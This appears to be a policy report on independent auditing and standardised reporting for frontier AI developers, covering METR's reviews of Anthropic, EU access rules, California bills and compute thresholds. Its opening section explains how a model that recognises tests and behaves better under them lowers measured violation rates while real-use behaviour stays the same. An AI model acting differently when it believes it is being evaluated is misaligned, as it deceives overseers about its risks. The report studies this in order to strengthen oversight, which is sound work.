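A model can still behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the questions are new and the testers are independent. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, found that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated.

A model that recognises when it is being tested can look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 8% of tasks it thinks are real, but in 1% of tasks it suspects are tests. If it recognises 70% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.1%. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.7%, and the developer can truthfully report that violations in testing have almost halved, even though both versions would break the rule 8% of the time in real use.

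Developers should report how often a model mentioned being tested, with separate results for those runs. This check is incomplete because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to compare test results with a random sample of logs from real use, including use inside the company. If violations are much more common in the logs, officials should stop relying on the test. The logs are less useful for rare and catastrophic behaviour, which may not appear in them.

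## Using independent auditors

A regulator can compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use only if someone outside the company, such as an independent auditor, can read the company's logs. Auditors examine a developer's claims using non-public evidence, which may include logs, internal documents, interviews with staff and unreleased models.

A cross-check can show that a reported figure is probably wrong, but an auditor can often find out why. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument using some of the non-public material behind it. METR reported in May that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that no outside estimate could have revealed.

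METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and criticised Anthropic for overlooking how far AI could speed up research before automating it completely. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. An auditor can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, so a regulator should ask the auditor to assess each separately. If Anthropic had reused the same argument for a much stronger model, the conclusion might have been wrong.

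### How much an auditor can see

People use the word "audit" for anything from reading a company's report to working in its offices for months. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed a common scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

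Higher assurance generally requires more access, which varied a lot in 2026:

| What the auditor can use | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Anyone reading Anthropic's published risk report of August 2026 | The company chose what to publish |
| The company's private report | The October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment | The auditor sees the company's account of the evidence |
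| Answers to questions, an interview and limited use of the model | The September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Most figures still come from the company |
| Internal data and staff, with access like an employee's | The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed | The company can redact the findings and end the access |
| Weights, source code and hosting computers, by legal order | The EU's rules of July 2026 | The order covers the model, not the whole company |

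Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR could also use the model for ten working days, with its reasoning visible, but ran only a few tests of its own, so most of the 212 scores were self-reported. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

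### The October review of misalignment

Anthropic's August report covers the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The published version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment it hasn't found. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

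Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the private version of this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

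A verdict like this goes out of date quickly. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough, each more capable model weakens the conclusion. The review also came out three months after the date it describes. An official who noted only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the most useful part of the review.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented but didn't change its conclusions. The public still had less evidence than the reviewers, because Anthropic had left some examples out of the public risk report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

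### The November assessment of research speed

For its next assessment, METR saw much more of the evidence first-hand. Its evaluators, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to Claude, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

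METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the rate had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of combined test scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
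|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A regulator would want to know which is right, because only the first would mean the speed-up is smaller than it looks.

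METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On the main estimate, AI would then add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the earlier rate, and other causes would add 0.18 times. At the top of the confidence interval, AI would add 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 times the earlier rate, enough to more than double it without other causes. So these figures don't show whether AI alone has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

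The public can see these estimates but little of the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached METR's conclusion.

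### What the public versions left out

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

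The published sentence was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the estimate had been 1.5. Regulators can avoid this problem by asking for a central estimate and a range, and refusing statements that give only an upper limit.

The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An official who had only the public sentence would have had little reason to ask whether they had crossed it.

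Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for keeping safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Anthropic said it made the November redactions specifically to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

That reason has some merit, because details of which research tasks AI speeds up most would show competitors where to invest and could hasten the acceleration that METR was trying to measure. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed only such details, and any company has an incentive to remove embarrassing ones. The reason also justifies withholding details only from the public, since officials with a duty of confidentiality could read the full report without helping any competitor.

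Auditors could at least give an opinion on the redactions. METR noted that the February report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and survey results, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude them. In June, Anthropic proposed that evaluators publish a view on whether a company's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis. A regulator could also require the company to publish redacted material after a year or two, when most of it would no longer help a competitor.

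### Access by legal order in the EU

METR needed Anthropic's permission for all these reviews, but under the AI Act the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's permission. It can do this if the documents it has demanded are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the procedure.

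The Commission has to specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It may ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a company can't comply by providing a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

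The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train the model to pass them. But the logs would also help investigators trace a leak, so the evaluators should keep their own records.

These access rules are better for examining a model than a company. They don't list a right to interview staff, for example, whereas METR's November team relied partly on interviews and staff numbers. To check how a company divides its chips, the Commission would mainly have to use its more limited power to demand documents.

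When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation and any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information, and the company can object to the choice. The Commission can recruit through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly.

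The rule on contracts will affect the most experienced evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so METR would probably have to declare agreements with much of the market. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such agreements, which seems sensible because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who have examined a frontier developer from the inside.

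The article on independence sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with a company they have evaluated. The same regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's file on a company's behalf. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

### Evaluators assigned by the state

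California's AB 1, the companion to the bill on monthly compute reports, would go beyond occasional evaluations by having the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. This would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) by the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Because the threshold is based on spending, AB 1 would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which most of SB 53 does not. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would lower California's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the same as Europe's.

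Developers would also have to assess the catastrophic risks of a model before using it internally. This is hard to enforce from outside, because a company could write the assessment in June and date it April. An evaluator on site could see whether employees were already using the model in May.

The bill would also allow the state's disaster agency, CalOES, to issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. An evaluator who found something dangerous could therefore alert an office with the power to act. METR can publish a warning, subject to redaction, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

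Legislators may still change the bill considerably. Much will depend on who pays the evaluators, how long each one stays at the same company and what they may publish. Bank regulators also place examiners inside large banks, and rotate them after a few years because people who share an office for a long time tend to see things the same way.

### Who chooses and rewards the auditor

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the banking precedent in September when he committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties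 to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

METR's published findings don't seem to favour Anthropic. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it estimated a speed-up that Anthropic had played down in public. But friendship can also influence which questions an auditor thinks to ask, and readers wouldn't notice the missing ones. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because an evaluator that a company can remove is a weak safeguard when the company has something serious to hide.

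An auditor is less likely to challenge a client that can reward it in other ways. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that overstated Enron's profits, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the listed companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

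AI companies can reward auditors with access as well as money. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but its work depends on access to AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. This is closer to the Enron problem, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A regulator would want to know how much Accenture earns from the partnership before relying on its findings.

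The obvious remedy is for the state to choose the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar arrangement on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a random sample of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories reduced their pollution. The rechecks may have mattered as much as the way auditors were paid, so a regulator should probably copy both.

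Such a scheme would be cheap for companies of this size. Five evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, less than 2% of the research spending of any developer that AB 1 would require to accept evaluators.

California has also considered regulating auditors directly, through another bill, SB 813. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 would have created a commission to write standards for AI audits. The commission would have set procedures for suspending auditors who had conflicts of interest, misrepresented their findings or kept poor records. Its members would have included the president of the state's accountancy board or a deputy.

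### Finding enough people and keeping secrets

More money won't quickly produce more qualified auditors. METR's November assessment took about 2.5 people 11 weeks to study one question at one company. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would require 12 or 13 people, and covering all 30 or so companies that the EU's AI Office has questioned would require about 75. Demand will also rise if more audits become compulsory. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

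The people who best understand how a frontier developer works have usually worked for one, and may still own shares or have close friends there. A regulator that excludes everyone with such ties will have few candidates, but the public is unlikely to trust its auditors if it ignores the problem. It could divide the work. Former employees who have sold their shares and declared their ties could advise on where to look, while people without ties examine the evidence and write the conclusions.

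Many audit tasks don't require a machine learning researcher. A careful accountant could have found the miscounted survey answer, and could compare a job scheduler's records with cloud invoices. Regulators could hire such people now and leave the few specialists to judge whether a test measures anything useful or whether a safety argument makes sense.

Auditors also create security risks. Each person with access to a model's weights is another possible target for thieves, and someone who works at several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic proposed in June that evaluators should not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but should otherwise be largely free to publish, including concerns about how the company treated them. That is a good basic rule, though it needs practical safeguards, such as requiring evaluators to work on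 the company's computers.

The simplest protection is to give auditors only the access they need to answer their question. An auditor checking a training compute figure needs the scheduler's records and the invoices, but not the model's weights. Checking whether a model has hidden abilities may require the weights, in which case the auditor should work inside the company's secure systems and be unable to take a copy away. The EU regulation follows this principle by requiring access to be appropriate to the purpose of each evaluation.

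## Putting the data into a form regulators can act on

An auditor may spend weeks on a developer's training records and write forty pages about them. The official who receives those pages usually has a narrower question, such as whether a model is above a legal threshold. A record helps the official answer it if it

- names the decision it serves;
- uses a fixed definition, so that officials can compare the figure with other companies' figures and with last quarter's;
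- gives a range as well as a single value;
- states who checked the figure, and against what.

A statement can be true and still meet none of the four criteria. For example, if a company writes that its new model used considerably more compute than the last one, officials learn nothing that would change a decision.

### The EU's documentation form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* comes with the EU's code of practice and asks for far more numbers than California or New York does.

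| Type of field | What the form asks for on behalf of the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Number | Parameters, training compute, energy used in training and amount of data; length of training in days and in chip-days; computation for a sample task with the finished model |
| Date or tick-box | Release dates, types of input and output, broad sources of training data |
| Identifier | A unique model name, the names of its public versions, any earlier models it builds on and, where available, a hash of the model files |
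| Free text | Design, training method, reasons for the main choices, data collection and filtering, intended uses, how the company measured compute and energy |

Software can read the numbers, dates, tick-boxes and identifiers if companies file them as data, but someone has to read the free text. A company that wrote up to every recommended word limit would send the AI Office about 2,700 words per model. If 30 companies each did this for one model, the total would be about 81,000 words, roughly the length of a novel.

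On the form, the AI Office can see training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but national authorities see only the order of magnitude. For a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a company might reasonably enter either 10^24, by dropping the 8, or 10^25, the nearest power of ten. A national authority therefore couldn't tell from this field whether the model was above or below the European threshold.

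Rounding also weakens the best check on the compute figure. Companies only have to report chip-days to one significant figure, so an entry of 200,000 days on H100 chips could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. At 40% utilisation, that range corresponds to between 5.1 × 10^24 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company presumably has the exact number in its logs, so the Commission could remove this error by asking for two more digits.

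The form has no field for a margin of error or for who checked a figure. Each company also describes its own way of measuring compute, unless the Commission adopts a common method in secondary legislation. Without one, officials may be unable to compare the figures two companies enter in the same field. The form handles missing energy data better. If a company can't estimate its energy use because a cloud provider hasn't supplied the necessary information, it enters "N/A" and explains what is missing, so officials won't mistake a gap for a zero.

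The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows the AI Office to request only the items strictly necessary for its task at the time. This protects companies from speculative requests but makes it hard for the office to build a table of all providers before it has a specific reason to compare them.

### California's reports and the OECD's questionnaire

When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the statute doesn't set a standard format or require any measurements of the model.

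The transparency report has seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Software could read the date and the lists of languages and outputs. Large developers also summarize, in free text, their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework.

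The framework is a separate document covering ten topics, including how the company sets its own danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. It describes procedures, so an official can learn what the company plans to do at a certain level of danger, but not how close its latest model is to that level.

A developer may publish the transparency report inside a longer document, such as the system card that companies often release with a new model. This saves companies work, but officials comparing five developers have to search five differently organised documents.

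The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary questionnaire in February 2025 for companies that follow the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. Its seven sections cover subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies answer mostly in free text and describe their general practices rather than a particular model, and the OECD publishes the answers. Later that year it reviewed submissions from 20 organisations and found, for example, that few outside the large technology companies used watermarks or similar tools. A regulator could use the answers to compare what organisations say they do, but not to place a model above or below a threshold.

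### A sample record

A better record could be quite short. The developer in this example is imaginary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision it serves | Whether the model has reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
| Model identifier | Example-3, version 3.1, with a hash of the weights |
| Quantity | Training compute, including pre-training, post-training and synthetic data |
| Value | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
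| Range | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP (30% either way) |
| Method | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| Dates | Describes 30 September 2026; received 31 October 2026 |
| Evidence grade | D |
| Confidentiality | Exact value for regulators only; order of magnitude may be public |

The evidence grade tells officials how thoroughly someone has checked the figure. Four grades are probably enough:

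| Grade | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|
| A | An outsider confirmed it with evidence the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's invoices |
| B | An independent auditor checked it against the developer's own records |
| C | It agrees with an outside estimate precise enough to have exposed a serious error |
| D | Only the developer vouches for it |

Officials should grade each figure separately, because a company may have excellent evidence for its total number of chips and none for how it divides them. A figure calculated from several others should get the lowest grade among them. For example, if the total is grade A but the number of chips assigned to the safety team is grade D, the safety team's percentage of the total is grade D. Grades don't measure precision, so even a grade A figure needs a range.

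The value in the sample record is below the threshold, but the range includes it, so the evidence doesn't justify either closing the file or accusing the company of failing to notify the Commission. Officials should request the hardware records: chip-hours for each type of chip, utilisation logs and cloud invoices.

Suppose the invoices show 5.5 million chip-hours, accurate to 2%, on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. The developer's logs put utilisation between 38% and 42%. The total is then

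5.5 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP

with a range of 7.4 × 10^24 to 8.5 × 10^24. All of this is below the threshold, so the official can close the inquiry and raise the grade from D to B. It can't be A, because the utilisation figure came from the developer. If the invoices had shown 7 million chip-hours, the range would still have included the threshold, and the next step would have been an audit.

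The 30% margin covers measurement errors but not work the company left out, so the record also has to list what the total includes.

### Combining records and finding contradictions

Officials will often have several figures for the same model, from the developer, a cloud company, an outside estimate and perhaps another government. Before comparing the figures, officials have to check that they describe the same version of the model. A hash can confirm that two sets of files are identical, but even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so the record should also list earlier versions. Officials then convert the figures to the same definition and time period.

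Software can then flag a contradiction whenever two ranges don't overlap. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP with a margin of 10%, so the true value should be at most 8.8 × 10^24. An estimate from invoices gives 1.1 × 10^25 with a margin of 15%, so the true value should be at least 9.4 × 10^24. At least one of the ranges must be wrong. The explanation may be innocent, such as invoices that include an abandoned training run or a second model.

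The database should keep both figures, with their sources, until someone finds out why they differ. Officials shouldn't average them, because the average, 9.5 × 10^24, looks like an ordinary result just under the threshold and hides the disagreement.

Officials should ask about a flagged discrepancy before opening a case, because some honestly reported figures will fail to match. Software that compares ten figures a month from each of five developers makes 600 comparisons a year. If honestly reported figures conflict 2% of the time, officials will get about 12 false alarms a year.

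Common identifiers would also help officials connect related incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents when each is too small to report. If incident records carried the same model identifier, officials could at least notice that one model was behind six minor events in three places.

Some contradictions will appear only when governments compare the information they hold. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, lets the state's AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, share incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that financial regulators already have a platform that states could use to share such confidential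 reports. Using it seems much better than emailing documents about unreleased models.

### Thresholds as triggers

A figure leads to action only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when it reaches a certain level. The legal threshold is a poor place to start asking questions, because a company just below it may really be above it. If reported figures can be wrong by a fraction m in either direction, officials should request records from

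legal threshold / (1 + m)

With a 30% margin of error, a regulator applying the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would inquire about any model reported at or above 10^25 / 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 10% margin, inquiries would start at 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so more accurate reports would mean fewer inquiries.

| Reported training compute | What officials do |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | File the report and check a random sample |
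| 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Request hardware records by a fixed date |
| 10^25 FLOP or more | Confirm that the company has notified the Commission, and apply the stricter duties |

Random checks are necessary because a company that knew the inquiry level could report a figure just below it, such as 7.6 × 10^24. If officials relied on outside estimates that may be wrong by a factor of three, they would have to start asking at 3.3 × 10^24. That would include many models far below the threshold, so a simple letter makes more sense as a first step than a full request for records.

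Legal thresholds also become outdated. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the trade-off between a broad definition, which puts unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models, and a narrow one, which misses dangerous models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reasons for moving a compute threshold in either direction. If models above 10^26 FLOP run for months without serious incidents, legislators may want to raise the threshold. If better training methods give smaller models the same abilities, they may want to lower it to cover those models.

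The choice of compute threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising the European threshold from 10^25 to California's 10^26 would therefore have excluded about five-sixths of the models then above the European threshold. The true counts are probably higher, because outsiders find it hard to estimate compute for models whose developers publish little.

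The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which is a useful backstop to the compute threshold. California's legislators considered but dropped a weaker version, in which the Attorney General would have reported on dangerous smaller developers but needed a new law to cover them. An early version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if they had cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators removed this provision too. CSIS notes that an equally capable small model made another way might have escaped the rule.

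Designating models by what they can do seems better than trying to list every technique, but officials need evidence to do so. A regulator could test a few models just below the threshold each year. If those models had the abilities that first led legislators to regulate models above the threshold, it would be too high.

### Could one submission serve every regulator?

Dunne (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU has similar aims but different requirements.

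| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, ten topics | Public, the same ten topics "in detail" | Public, similar topics | Under the code of practice |
| Report on each model | Public, mostly free text | Same as California | Public, similar | Documentation on request; safety report to the AI Office |
| Training compute figure | Not required | Not required | Probably not required | Required |
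| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Regular summaries | No separate summary |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional | Optional | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

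The Illinois deadline comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days, which may come from an earlier version of the bill.

One framework and one transparency report should satisfy both California and New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' requirements identical, although New York may require more detail in practice. Illinois would probably accept much the same documents, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds. The annual audit in Illinois would need a separate report.

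New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement from each large developer, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In New York, the statement names the company's main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it at least every two years. The state's AI office decides the statement's form and required information, so New York could probably add a compute record like the sample above without a new law, and the other states could copy it.

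A federal standard might simplify compliance further. California and New York can accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule only for incident reports, but Illinois can also accept one for frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The developer has to opt in, and breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking the state's law.

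The EU couldn't simply accept the American documents. It requires figures that the states don't collect, and its code covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that the state laws leave out. The EU and the states also define training compute differently. The state laws count the original training run and later modifications but don't mention synthetic data, which the EU includes. The developer in an earlier example, which used 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, post-training and synthetic data, could arguably count only 9 × 10^24 under California's law.

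The best solution is to share the facts and leave the legal conclusions to each government. If the developer reported the three components separately, each regulator could add up the ones its law includes. The developer would submit one set of records, with a confidentiality level on each field, and every regulator would receive the fields it was entitled to see. The developer would still have to write separate risk assessments for the EU.

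Developers may not volunteer the same documentation to every regulator. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can cheaply give Europe full documentation and other markets the minimum, because the model stays the same and only the paperwork changes. But a company that has documented its model for Europe already has most of the facts missing from its California filings, so sending them there too would cost very little.

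### The objection that forms only create paperwork

Companies and their investors complain that reporting laws cost too much for what they achieve. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs that far outweigh their local benefits, and they object to "complex, costly administrative processes". Both write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

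Cost is a weak argument against these forms, because a company with over $500 million in revenue would spend relatively little to produce a few thousand words and some figures from existing logs. The doubt about their benefits is harder to dismiss, because a developer could complete the seven basic items in California's transparency report without revealing anything about danger, and a large developer could add that its assessments found the risk to be low.

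Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reply that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies, not to settle everything itself. AEI similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments support asking companies for information, but they don't justify leaving so much of it in free text. Legislators in 2028 will struggle to learn from two years of reports if every company has described its risks in its own terms.

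According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois will no longer rely only on documents that developers write about themselves. Audits should make false statements riskier, but they won't fix a form with the wrong questions. Even if an auditor confirms that a company followed its own framework, officials may still be unable to tell whether its model is more dangerous than a competitor's.

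Regulators can reduce paperwork by deleting every field where no plausible answer would change what they do. An office concerned with catastrophic risk could probably do without the list of supported languages, but it would need unrounded chip-hours. After a year, it could count how many decisions it had used each field for and remove any it hadn't used.

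## Publishing data the public can use

An official who doesn't understand a figure can ask the developer about it. Most other people see the same figure in a headline or a chart, often without its definition or date. If a regulator published its records unedited, it would reveal confidential details and still leave most readers confused.

### Where the public gets its figures

| Source | What it measures | How its makers get the numbers | Main weakness |
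|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports, such as system cards | Whatever the company chooses or the law requires | Staff run the tests and write the report | Often nobody outside has checked them |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much companies disclose | Researchers score each company on 100 items | A false disclosure can earn the same point as a true one |
| Stanford AI Index | The whole field, from research to public opinion | Staff collect data from many other organisations | Appears once a year |
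| Epoch AI's databases | Models, chips, data centres and test scores | Researchers read public documents and estimate what is missing | Some estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more |
| Our World in Data | Long-term trends, mostly in charts | Editors republish other people's data with notes on its origin | Errors in the original data carry over |

*The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the broadest of these. It has nine chapters, and readers can download the underlying data. It came out in April, so by December many of its figures are about a year old.

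The AI Index and Our World in Data have both used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so a number that appears in all three places is probably a single estimate repeated. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by confidence, and even those with the highest confidence label can be off by about a factor of three. A chart that shows each model as a single dot omits this uncertainty.

In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, one of the AI Index's creators, compared the lack of common units in AI to car companies never having agreed on horsepower, so that one advertised its engines in "foxpower" and another in "flypower". Developers' figures for safety research still have this problem, because each company decides for itself what counts as safety.

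### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, came out in December 2025. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. The index scores 13 companies on 100 items, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run and how it divides compute among its teams. Two researchers independently judged whether each company satisfied each item, and a company earned one point for each item it satisfied. The researchers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies then saw their scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

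| Edition | Companies or developers scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score in 2025, 14 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Companies did worst on the inputs to their models, which are what a regulator most needs to know about. They averaged 9 points out of 34 for data, compute and other resources, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got three at most.

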